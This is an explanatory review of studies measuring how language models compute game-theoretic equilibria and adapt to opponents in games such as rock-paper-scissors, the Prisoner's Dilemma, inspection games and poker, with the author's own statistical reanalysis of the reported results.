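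The strict output format also complicates the task, because the model has to return a single object in JSON, a standard data format, containing two lists of probabilities. This leaves little room for written working, the main advantage of a reasoning model. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, produced a valid answer only 8% of the time and scored about 1%. Nie and colleagues rightly don't treat this result as a measure of its reasoning.

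Even the trained models failed on almost all 12×12 games. To find out why, the researchers first added irrelevant text to 3×3 games until the prompts were as long as those for 12×12 games. Success was still 83%, so long prompts weren't the main problem.

They then embedded a 3×3 game in a 12×12 table. Each of the nine new rows gave the row player lower payoffs than any in the original game, and each new column gave the row player higher ones, which is worse for the column player. Neither player should ever use the new actions, so the equilibrium stays the same. The model trained on solutions succeeded on 95% of these games, but on only 6% when the extra entries were random numbers, which changes the equilibrium.

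Both versions require two lists of twelve probabilities, so the length of the answer can't explain the difference. The model failed because the game had many actions that all mattered. The experiment doesn't show that the model reasons about dominance step by step, though, because a row of unusually low numbers is easy to spot. Formatting could also fail separately. Training on games from 3×3 to 5×5 raised success on 7×7 games to 62%, but the model then produced no valid answers for 12×12 games.

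These failures come from a small model answering in a restrictive format, so we can't infer from them what the strongest models can do. But they show that a good score on famous games is weak evidence that a model can compute equilibria. A linear programming solver gets every one of these anonymous games right, so a model that can write and run code would only need to set up the problem correctly.

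### The strongest models on unfamiliar games

Testing stronger models requires harder games, and the games must be new to rule out recall. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that generates two-player betting games with hidden cards. In one of the hardest, the deck has eight cards and each player gets three. Players can pay to look at an opponent's card, and some get a chance to swap one. Each king a player holds at the end takes 3 points off their hand. No model could have memorized the solution to such a game, although general knowledge of poker might still help.

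Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches of 50 generated games. GPT-6 Astra, added in September 2026, came first, averaging 0.72 chips per game above the field, but its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, came last at 2.56 chips below the average.

To measure how close models come to equilibrium, which a ranking can't show, Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games exactly and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. Each model played both seats of every deal, so a player who made no mistakes would average zero. The five frontier models averaged −0.004 chips per deal, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.28. The three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal.

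They also checked individual decisions and found that 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's were as good as any alternative against an equilibrium opponent. For the frontier models together, the figure fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest third, and for the weakest models it fell from 89% to 69%. The results for the hardest third come from only two of its 16 games, because most were too large to solve. Outside that third, the first half of the common claim holds for the best models of 2026 in games they had not seen before.

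They are also good at finding the best response to a strategy they know. In one experiment, models played against a program, sometimes with a full description of its strategy. Scores ran from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best, though luck could push a score slightly above 1. With the description, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.98 and 1.02 on five solved games. Without it, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way. Over all the games in the experiment, it earned an estimated 0.45 more chips per game with the description, but the gain was not statistically significant.

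More reasoning seems to help, but the evidence is weak. Shadarevian and colleagues ran four models at low and high effort on the same deals, and each model won more chips at high effort. The gains ranged from 0.06 chips per game for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant, and it came from three games.

Earnings also varied with what the models reasoned about. In games where a player's own cards were especially informative, models that reasoned more about those cards earned more. Planning ahead was linked to higher earnings in games where a good move depends on later play. Reasoning about the opponent was not linked to higher earnings, even in games where the opponent's identity mattered most. But each match was a single deal against an unknown opponent, so the models could learn very little about the other player.

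### Stating a mixed strategy and playing it

A model can break even against an equilibrium opponent without playing an equilibrium strategy itself. In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, always playing paper would break even against the equilibrium mix, but an opponent who noticed the habit could exploit it.

Most models in the GENSTRAT tournament are predictable in a similar way. Shadarevian and colleagues found that they typically fail to randomize as equilibrium play requires, and that the strongest model almost always gives the same answer in the same situation. This lack of randomness is compatible with the 99.1% of good decisions, because a player in equilibrium randomizes only among equally good actions.

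So far the models have lost little by being predictable. The researchers estimated that an opponent exploiting this predictability would gain about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest. They assumed that the model played its other moves according to the equilibrium, so an opponent who could exploit all of its habits at once might gain more. Players in the tournament had no chance to exploit these habits because they had no memory of earlier deals and didn't know whom they were facing. In a long match against one observant opponent, a model that always gives the same answer would be easier to exploit.

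The test by Nie and colleagues can't detect this weakness because the model only has to list probabilities, not act on them. A model could correctly state probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter and then play paper every time. A model that can run code can easily avoid this by using a random number generator to choose its move.

In one generated game, a model worked out the correct strategy but still lost chips. The game has three cards, and everyone can see who holds the queen, so an opponent who bets must have the jack or the king. In equilibrium, that opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times out of 13, which makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the queen. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both derived this solution in their written reasoning. Because the game was new, this is good evidence that they computed the solution rather than recalled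 it.

But the other models hardly ever bluffed. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which was correct against opponents that bet only with the king. GPT-6 Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed with the jack against Llama 3.3 70B, which always called with the queen. The model that came first overall finished 0.95 chips below the average in this game.

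## What did the study that reported the gap find?

The GENSTRAT tournament gave models almost no chance to learn about an opponent. By contrast, in an earlier test that Zheng and colleagues ran in June 2025, models played the same opponent for 50 rounds and saw the result of each round.

Zheng and colleagues tested three pairs of models, each matching a model that answers without long reasoning with a reasoning model: GPT-4o with o1, DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (using extended thinking). All six date from 2024 or early 2025. They concluded that reasoning models come close to optimal play in games with an explicit solution but "lag when success hinges on theory-of-mind and flexible opponent modeling".

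### Two bots that follow a rule

The study used Zhang and colleagues' modified version of rock-paper-scissors. The opponents were two simple bots that Zhang and colleagues had written for an experiment with people. Each bot chooses its next move based on its last move and whether that move won. Upgrading means switching to the move that beats the last one, such as from rock to paper. Downgrading means switching to the move that loses to the last one, such as from rock to scissors.

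- The win-stay bot repeats its move after a win and upgrades after a loss.
- The lose-stay bot downgrades after a win and repeats its move after a loss.

Each bot follows its rule 80% of the time and makes each of the other two moves 10% of the time. After a tie, it picks at random. Zhang and colleagues excluded bots that a player could beat with the same response every round, such as downgrading.

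Suppose the player has just used rock. The table shows what each bot will probably do next, and the best reply.

| Last round | Win-stay bot's likely move | Best reply | Lose-stay bot's likely move | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock lost to paper | Paper | Scissors (downgrade) | Rock | Paper (upgrade) |
| Rock beat scissors | Rock | Paper (upgrade) | Scissors | Rock (stay) |

The same pattern holds if the player has just used paper or scissors. After a tie, every action is equally likely to win, though rock earns the most points on average.

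Zheng and colleagues don't say how well a perfect player would do, but the bots' rules are enough to work it out. After a win or a loss, the best reply wins 80% of the time, ties 10% and loses 10%. After a tie, each result has a probability of one third. If $t$ is the long-run share of ties, then

$$t = 0.1(1-t) + \tfrac{1}{3}t, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \tfrac{3}{23} \approx 0.13.$$

A round that follows a win or a loss adds an average of $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$ to the player's lead in wins, and a round that follows a tie adds nothing. The lead therefore grows by $0.7 \times 0.87 \approx 0.61$ per round, or about 30 wins over 50 rounds. A player who played randomly for 20 rounds while working out the rule, then used it for the remaining 30, would still finish about 18 wins ahead.

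A player who ignored the bot and used the equilibrium mix would expect to score as many points as the bot. The models couldn't have calculated this mix at the start because the prompt told them only that a win is worth more than a tie and a tie more than a loss. They had to learn the exact points from the feedback. When models played each other, they chose the three actions about equally often, as people had. This departs from equilibrium but is weak evidence that they couldn't calculate the equilibrium mix.

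### The scores

Each model played each bot three times. The table gives its average lead over the bot after 50 rounds, with each reasoning model below its counterpart.

| Player | Wins, win-stay bot | Points, win-stay bot | Wins, lose-stay bot | Points, lose-stay bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | +36.0 | −6.3 | −23.3 |
| o1 (reasoning) | +5.3 | +24.0 | −6.0 | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −8.7 | −5.7 | −15.3 |
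| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | +7.0 | +15.3 | −20.3 | −52.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | +2.7 | −1.0 | −7.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | +6.0 | +18.0 | +0.7 | +13.3 |
| Average of the six models | +4.5 | +14.6 | −6.4 | −15.6 |
| People | +2.0 | +6.3 | +6.4 | +24.7 |

Neither people nor models came close to a lead of 30. People finished slightly ahead of both bots, while the models on average beat the first and lost to the second. Zheng and colleagues attribute the models' results to rigidity. People repeated a winning move over 20 percentage points more often against the lose-stay bot than against the other bot, which is the right adjustment. The models kept downgrading after losses against both bots.

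The human scores come from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which 99 people played 100 rounds against the win-stay bot and 97 played 100 rounds against the lose-stay bot. People finished 4.7 wins ahead of the win-stay bot and 19.1 ahead of the lose-stay bot. Zheng and colleagues report leads of 2.0 and 6.4, less than half as large, possibly because they counted only the first 50 rounds. If so, people's lead over the lose-stay bot grew about twice as fast in the second half, and 50 rounds may be too few to show how well a slow learner can play. In a later test with 300-round games, reported in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), newer models won more often than people did.

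### A habit can look like adaptation

Before facing the bots, the models played each other and copies of themselves. Zheng and colleagues tested whether each player's move depended on the result of the previous round. It did in 63 of 126 model records and 36 of 90 human records. The human records were twice as long, which makes dependence easier to detect, so the real difference is probably larger.

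The most common pattern among the models was to downgrade after a loss. GPT-4o and o1 did so more than 70% of the time. People have a milder form of this habit. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016), 31 people played 225 rounds against a computer that chose at random. After a loss, they tended to switch, more often by downgrading than by upgrading.

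A player who downgrades after a loss is in effect using a crude opponent model, which predicts that the opponent will repeat the winning move. For example, a player whose rock has just lost to paper switches to scissors, which beats paper. The win-stay bot repeats a winning move 80% of the time, so the player wins 80% of the rounds that follow a loss. The lose-stay bot downgrades after 80% of its wins, in this case from paper to rock, so the player loses 80% of those rounds.

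The first four rows below are our own calculations of the expected lead in wins over 50 rounds for fixed habits like this, and the other rows are the study's results. The player follows each habit only after the stated result and otherwise chooses at random. In the 70% version, the player is equally likely to stay or upgrade after the other 30% of losses.

| Player | Win-stay bot | Lose-stay bot |
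|---|---|---|
| Best reply to each bot | +30 | +30 |
| Downgrades after every loss | +9 | −21 |
| Downgrades after 70% of losses | +6 | −8 |
| Stays after every win | 0 | +21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| o1 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| Average of the six models | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |

The habit hurts more against the lose-stay bot than it helps against the win-stay bot because a loss to the lose-stay bot usually leads to another loss, which triggers the habit again. Against the win-stay bot, each success interrupts the habit.

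DeepSeek-R1's scores are close to those of a player who downgrades after every loss, and o1's are close to those of the 70% version. The scores can't prove that either model played this way throughout, but this habit is enough to explain them. A lead of 5 or 7 wins over the win-stay bot therefore isn't evidence that a model had worked out what the bot was doing. The habit predicts a smaller lead than GPT-4o's 12.3, so GPT-4o may have learned something more or been lucky.

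The human scores also call for caution. A player who repeats winning moves and otherwise picks at random should beat the lose-stay bot by 21 wins and break even with the win-stay bot. People did do better against the lose-stay bot, and they tended to repeat winning moves against it. But Zhang and colleagues found that people hadn't mastered the other half of the best reply, upgrading after a loss. Against the win-stay bot, people tended to change moves after a loss, but not reliably in the right direction.

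People adjusted to the bot they were facing, while the models on average hardly did. But people only needed to notice that repeating a winning move kept working, and Q-learning can learn that without predicting the opponent's moves.

### How much could be chance?

Three matches are a small sample. A player who chooses at random wins, ties and loses a third of the rounds each. The lead then changes by +1, 0 or −1 per round, with a variance of 2/3. The standard deviation of the average lead over three 50-round matches is

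$$\sqrt{\frac{50 \times 2/3}{3}} \approx 3.3,$$

so random play would give an average between −6.5 and +6.5 about 95% of the time. Zheng and colleagues don't report this range, but it changes how their results look.

Against the lose-stay bot, the scores of o1 (−6.0), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are within the range expected from chance. DeepSeek-R1's −20.3 is about six standard deviations below zero, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The other five models averaged −3.7, whereas chance would usually keep an average of five within 2.9 of zero. That average suggests some shared weakness, but the large loss that stands out in the study is DeepSeek-R1's.

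Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the third reasoning model, finished ahead of both bots. Its leads are small enough to be luck, so they show neither that it adapted nor that it struggled. Zheng and colleagues cite only o1 and DeepSeek-R1 when they argue that reasoning models fail to adapt.

The pairs of models don't support a general claim about reasoning. In total points against both bots, o1 finished 16 ahead and GPT-4o 13 ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 31 ahead and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5 behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 37 behind and DeepSeek-V3 24 behind. The reasoning model did better in two of the three pairs, but two random players could easily differ by up to about 37 points on this measure, and all three gaps are smaller than that. Zheng and colleagues' more careful statement that reasoning gave "no clear advantage" against the bots fits these results better than the claim that reasoning models struggle.

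### Did the bots call for theory of mind?

Neither bot has beliefs or goals, and the models were told that they were playing a "computer algorithm". To beat either bot, a player only has to count how often it stays, upgrades or downgrades after each result. After losing ten rounds to the lose-stay bot, a player would typically have seen it repeat its winning move once and downgrade eight times, which is good evidence against the prediction that the models' habit relies on.

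Zhang and colleagues suspected that theory of mind would not be possible against opponents like these. They expected people to fall back on simple habits, which was one reason for using bots. The results can therefore show that a model failed to find a pattern in its opponent's moves, but not whether it can infer what an opponent believes.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The evidence that reasoning models do well in games with a clear solution comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Zheng and colleagues copied the design of Dal Bó's experiment, using the version in which each player earns 65 points for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection. Some games had a known length of one, two or four rounds. In others, each round led to another with probability $\delta$, set at 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives average lengths of one, two and four rounds.

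Each session had 24 players, four copies of each model, and each player had a different partner in every game. The prompt described the model as an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, who would be paid for the points it earned. The table shows how often each model cooperated, as a percentage.

| Player | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
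| GPT-4o | 22 | 38 | 47 | 31 | 48 | 37 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 25 | 21 | 3 | 23 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 25 | 31 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 25 | 38 | 41 | 63 | 65 | 66 |
| All models | 16 | 21 | 24 | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| People | 10 | 10 | 21 | 9 | 27 | 38 |

A game with $\delta = 0$ always ends after one round, so the first and fourth columns show results for the same game, described in different words. Defecting is the dominant strategy in that game. DeepSeek-R1 defected every time and o1 almost every time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in a quarter of the games under one description and nearly two thirds under the other. The first half of the claim therefore holds for two of the three reasoning models.

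Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about possible future rounds makes language models cooperate even when there are no more rounds, but this effect comes almost entirely from the two Claude models. The other four models cooperated in an average of about 9% of games under both descriptions.

They also found that people cooperated more when $\delta$ rose from 0.5 to 0.75, while the models' overall rate stayed at 38%. The human figures are not quite comparable, because they combine two versions of the game with different payoffs and leave out everyone's first three games with each rule. In the version the models played, people in Dal Bó's data cooperated about 13%, 17% and 36% of the time for the three values of $\delta$. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if $\delta$ is above about 0.54, so people's cooperation rose most when $\delta$ crossed that threshold, as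 theory predicts. The models look even less sensitive to $\delta$ in this corrected comparison than in the original.

Leaving out people's early games matters most when $\delta = 0$. In Dal Bó's experiment, people cooperated 26% of the time in their first game under that rule and 5% in their tenth. The models played only about four games under each rule, so their higher cooperation rate when $\delta = 0$ may be partly due to having less experience.

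The longer games are harder to judge, because cooperation rates alone can't show whether o1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose well against the partners they met. The two models hardly ever cooperated at $\delta = 0.75$, but mutual defection is only one of the equilibria there. Defecting is the better choice against a partner that cooperates regardless, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have done, but not against one that plays the grim strategy.

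These two models also defected almost all the time in every version of the game. This may reflect reasoning that defecting is dominant in a single round, but a fixed tendency to defect would produce nearly the same results. Distinguishing these explanations requires a game in which cooperating is dominant, such as the harmony game that de Melo and colleagues later gave to newer models.

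## Have later reasoning models learned to adapt to opponents?

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model newer than those in Zheng and colleagues' study can adapt to opponents. Between August and October 2025, the researchers had 2,099 separate copies of language models play two repeated games against programs that react to the player, and compared them with 251 people. OpenAI's GPT-5, the only reasoning model they tested, did about as well as people in one game and clearly better in the other.

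### The inspection game

The player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Working is the right choice if the employer inspects, and shirking is right if not. Under the paper's formulas, the right choice earns 50 points and the wrong one earns none, so a player who chooses by coin flip averages 25 points a round whatever the employer does.

The employer was a program based on earlier human play. It tracked how often the employee worked, allowed for what the employee might expect it to do, and added some randomness. Each match lasted 150 rounds. The table shows average points per round.

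| Player | Ordinary prompt | Asked to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 26.6 | not tested |
| People | 27.3 | not tested |

The difference between GPT-5 and people is small enough to be chance. Both earned only a little more than a player flipping a coin would, but with at least 10,000 rounds for each, that margin is unlikely to be luck. Under the ordinary prompt, the other models did worse than a coin-flipper would. DeepSeek's model shirked in 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95%, and the employer responded by inspecting more often.

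The second column shows the effect of predict-then-act prompting, which asks the model to forecast the opponent's move before choosing its own. All three models earned much more with it, but not always because they forecast well. DeepSeek's forecasts were no better than chance, and its 25.1 points are what it would have earned by flipping a coin. Its score rose mainly because it had been shirking almost every time and now did so less often. Gemini's forecasts were worse than chance. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. If it acted on every forecast, its score implies that it was right about 56% of the time.

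### Influence play

To find out how the players chose, Sohail and colleagues fitted several models of learning to their choices. One was fictitious play, and another learned only from rewards, as in Q-learning. A third, called influence play, also allows for the effect of the employee's own choices on the employer. If $p$ is the employee's estimate of the chance that the employer won't inspect, the new estimate after a round is

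$$p + \eta\,(P - p) + \kappa\,(Q - q).$$

$P$ is 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 if it did. $Q$ is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if not, and $q$ is the employee's estimate of the probability the employer gave to the employee working. The parameters $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set the size of the two adjustments. When $\kappa = 0$, only the employer's past choices count, and the formula reduces to fictitious play.

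Suppose $p$ is 0.5, $\eta$ is 0.3 and $\kappa$ is 0.1, which makes $q$ 0.2 in the paper's version of the game. If the employee works and the employer inspects, fictitious play lowers the estimate $p$ to 0.35, because the employer has just inspected. Influence play lowers it only to 0.43, because an employer who has just seen the employee work has less reason to inspect next time.

Influence play predicted the choices of both people and GPT-5 better than the alternatives did, but it captures only a small part of their behavior. Its fit scores imply that it gave each human choice an average probability of about 54%, and each of GPT-5's about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Simulated players using GPT-5's fitted parameters switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, whereas GPT-5 switched in 53%.

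The best-fitting model of behavior can still be a poor one. Reward learning best fit DeepSeek's model under the ordinary prompt, but simulations based on it worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek's model worked in 1%.

### Rock-paper-scissors against three bots

In the other game, a win added 1 point, a loss subtracted 1 and a tie scored 0. Each player faced bots of three levels for 40 rounds each, except that each copy of a language model faced only one bot. The level-0 bot tends to follow its own past habits. The level-1 bot predicts that the player will follow their own past habits and tries to beat the predicted move. The level-2 bot predicts that the player will choose moves the way the level-1 bot does.

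These levels are one higher than the orders in de Weerd and colleagues' simulations. The level-1 bot needs only the player's past moves, much like the zero-order Ana. The level-2 bot attributes a belief to the player, and beating it consistently takes the kind of reasoning the second-order Ana used.

GPT-5 outscored people and DeepSeek's chat model against all three bots. It was the only player that did better as the bots became more sophisticated, gaining about 2.3 points per 40 rounds for each extra level. People's scores fell by about 1.3 points per level, and those of DeepSeek's model fell by 9.3. GPT-5 may have done better against the more sophisticated bots because a bot that reasons in a fixed way is easier to predict than one that drifts with its own habits, provided the player can follow the reasoning.

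Predict-then-act prompting had no clear effect on the DeepSeek model's overall score in this game, but it roughly halved the drop in score with each increase in the bot's level, to 4.6 points. If the overall score stayed the same, the prompt must therefore have helped against the level-2 bot and hurt against the level-0 bot.

Sohail and colleagues again fitted models to the choices. A model from de Weerd's group best described GPT-5's choices. In this model, a player simulates its opponent's reasoning at several orders and relies on whichever has predicted well. The researchers used another model to estimate, in each round, what level each player thought it was facing. By this estimate, GPT-5 usually played one level above each of the three bots, which is the right reply. For people, this pattern was clear only against the level-0 bot.

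This is the strongest evidence so far that a reasoning model can adapt to an opponent that reasons about it, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The beliefs are estimates from the choices, not anything that GPT-5 reported. In 45% of rounds, no single belief was dominant.
- Players whose estimated level was right more often didn't score significantly higher. The correlation was 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.16 for people. Copies of one model differ little from each other, which may hide a link for GPT-5, but that doesn't explain the weak link for people.
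- The bots reason in much the same way as the models used in the analysis. GPT-5 might do worse against an opponent that follows some other rule.
- People had three seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, while the language models had no time limit and could see the last ten rounds. GPT-5's lead over people may partly reflect this.
- The moves were called J, Q and Z, because language models tend to favour some of the usual names over others. The result may not carry over to a game with familiar labels.

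The comparison with DeepSeek's chat model can't show that reasoning made the difference either, because the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) looked inside a model as it played 250 repeated games, 50 against each of five types of opponent, and searched its internal layers for seven groups of concepts. Five groups followed similar patterns against every opponent, while the other two varied more. Signs of one of those two, the idea of being exploited, were rarest against an opponent that always defects, where mutual defection leaves nobody to exploit. The model therefore represented some differences between opponents, but most of what the researchers could detect was similar across them.

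### Adapting to a description

A player can also adapt before the first move if it knows something about the opponent. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, studied this in games played only once. They assessed a model's beliefs about its opponent separately from whether its choice was a best response to those beliefs.

Eight models were first told how many steps ahead the opponent reasoned. Most worked out the right reply even when that number was large, and the reasoning models did so more reliably. In Nagel's guessing game, many of the errors were arithmetic mistakes.

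They then let the models form their own beliefs and varied only the description of the opponent. The table shows the most common level of the guesses from four reasoning models. "Equilibrium" means the model directly chose the equilibrium guess of 0.

| Model | No description | A human | A language model | An expert | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
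| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 3 | 2 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| o3-mini | equilibrium | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |

Level 2 was best among Nagel's students. These models could clearly reason further, so they seem to have stopped there because they expected people to stop early. They judged experts less accurately, since 0 was too low a guess even among Camerer and colleagues' game theorists.

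The models also played a version of the 11–20 money-request game in which both players receive the amount they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other earns a bonus of 20. Equilibrium play requires randomizing, but the models kept choosing the same action or the same few actions, as most models in the GENSTRAT tournament did. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random their text is, made little difference.

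Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested more models but didn't vary the opponent. They had 22 models play 13 one-shot games, 30 times each, and estimated $\tau$, the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy model, while allowing for random errors that become rarer at higher steps. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led overall, but longer chains of reasoning did not consistently produce better decisions.

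An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, shows how unstable the estimates are. In the basic competitive game, $\tau$ was 4.7 for o1 and 0.1 for DeepSeek-R1. In the basic game with mixed motives, it was 0.1 for o1 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-R1, and a model from IBM with only 3 billion parameters scored highest. Asking Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step raised its score from 1.1 to 4.3 in the competitive game but lowered it from 3.6 to 1.5 in a signalling game. With 30 choices per game, some of this variation is probably noise.

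### Working out the opponent's level from its moves

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) compared telling a model its opponent's level with showing it 30 of the opponent's past moves. They designed four games in which each level up to at least 9 leads to a different move, so a player's move reveals its level. In one, based on the money-request game, players ask for between 50 and 70 and earn a large bonus for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and so on.

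The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the move one level above its opponent's. The first figure is for when the model knew the opponent's level, and the second is for when it saw past moves with the least random noise.

| Model | Money request | All-pay auction | Demand game | Five-player ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
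| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 55 |

When the level was known, the models' stated beliefs and moves almost always agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower because it usually stopped one step short against deeper opponents. It computed each step correctly but miscounted how many it needed.

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy drops sharply when models have to infer their opponent's level. In the demand game, though, the drop may come largely from the scoring. Two players each claim part of 20 points. If the claims total 20 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, the lower claimant gets 80% of their claim and the other gets nothing. A level-0 player claims all 20 and a level-5 player claims 15, so Zhang and Sarkar count only 14 as correct against a level-5 opponent.

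But the past moves contain deliberate errors. The study's formula has a level-5 opponent claim 15 only about 49% of the time, 14 a quarter of the time, and usually a lower number in the remaining rounds. Against that mixture, claiming 14 earns an average of 5.5 points, while claiming 12 earns 8.4. A model that chose the best response to those moves would therefore be scored as two levels off. This fits the results, because accuracy stays at 6% or below even when answers one level off count as correct.

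In the money-request game, by contrast, the same formula makes a level-5 opponent repeat its intended move about 93% of the time. The models did well in this game, but they could have done so by responding to the opponent's most common number, without reasoning about its level.

The models' written reasoning gives weaker evidence about theory of mind. DeepSeek v4 Pro mentioned what the opponent expected it to do in 66% of the trials with past moves, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 6%. All four models were more accurate in trials where they did this. DeepSeek v4 Pro's accuracy, for example, was 21% in those trials and 10% in the others. But the models may have reasoned this way more often in easier trials, which could explain the difference.

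### Poker and games of deception

Richer games leave more room for opponent modelling, but make it harder to measure. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 20 sessions of poker against each other, 19 of them 100 hands long. In half the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. These notes soon described the opponents' habits and sometimes their beliefs, as in "He's adapted to my 3-bets so I need to flat more" (meaning call more often instead of raising again).

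The agents without memory scored zero on the study's scale of theory of mind, but the scale rated agents' notes, and these agents were not allowed to write any. The zero therefore doesn't show that they never thought about their opponents. Of 56 descriptions of an opponent in the other agents' notes, 55% pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than chance. Since all three players were copies of the same model, there may have been few real differences between them to find.

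The agents with notes also followed a standard chart of opening moves less often, in 67% of decisions compared with 79% for agents without notes. Lin and Hou interpret this as exploitation, but the chart is a cautious rule of thumb rather than an equilibrium strategy. In each session, either all the agents had notes or none did, so the study doesn't show whether an agent with notes would win chips from one without them.

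Contests between models have involved far more play. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, which is run by Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle. By November 2026, it had held 147,015 matches between 39 models in ten games. Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. In two-player no-limit poker, 28 models played 29,932 matches of 100 hands each, or about 3 million hands.

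A model can win at poker by playing close to equilibrium, as Cepheus did, so a high rank doesn't show that it adapts to opponents. But the contest suggests that skill at poker is partly separate from skill at planning. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had almost the same overall rating in an earlier release, but Sol won their poker series by 118 matches to 82, while Opus 5 did better in every board game except chess. Sol generated about twice as much reasoning per turn as Opus 5 in poker, and Opus 5 generated more in the board games, so effort may explain part of the difference.

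To win games of deception, players have to influence what others believe, so calculating safe moves isn't enough. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret team tries to kill off the other players before they identify its leader. Patel reports that some models carried out elaborate joint bluffs and others uncovered them by pooling information, but also that the models showed weaknesses in long-term strategy.

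*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates for a small model, Qwen3-4B, in games with hidden roles. After training on three games, it won 81% of the time against the much larger Gemma-3-27B, up from 33%. In three other games, its win rate rose from 39% to 54%, so some of what it learned carried over, but much of it was specific to the games it had practised.

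### Why the results disagree

Zheng and colleagues found no clear advantage for reasoning models against their two bots, while GPT-5 beat all three bots in Sohail and colleagues' study. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5 is newer and stronger. Two other results would fit this explanation. Newer models won more often than people did in the 300-round games that Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues ran, and GPT-5.4 beat a model that Xie and colleagues had trained for hide-and-seek in matches of that game.

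The opponents also differ. Zheng and colleagues' bots follow a rule based on the last result, whereas the level-1 and level-2 bots try to outguess the player. A model that expects its opponent to reason is right about the level-2 bot but wrong about a bot that mechanically repeats its winning moves. Neither study tested GPT-5 against the mechanical bots, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the opponent.

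Sohail and colleagues also ran many more matches, about 189 per model against each bot, compared with Zheng and colleagues' three. Over that many 40-round matches, the average score of a player choosing at random has a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points, so Sohail and colleagues could detect much smaller differences.

The same model's results can change with the prompt and reasoning effort. When the prompt called the opponent an expert instead of a human, o3 moved from a level 2 guess to the equilibrium guess. GPT-5 played at medium effort and might score higher with more, but this is uncertain because longer reasoning has had mixed results.

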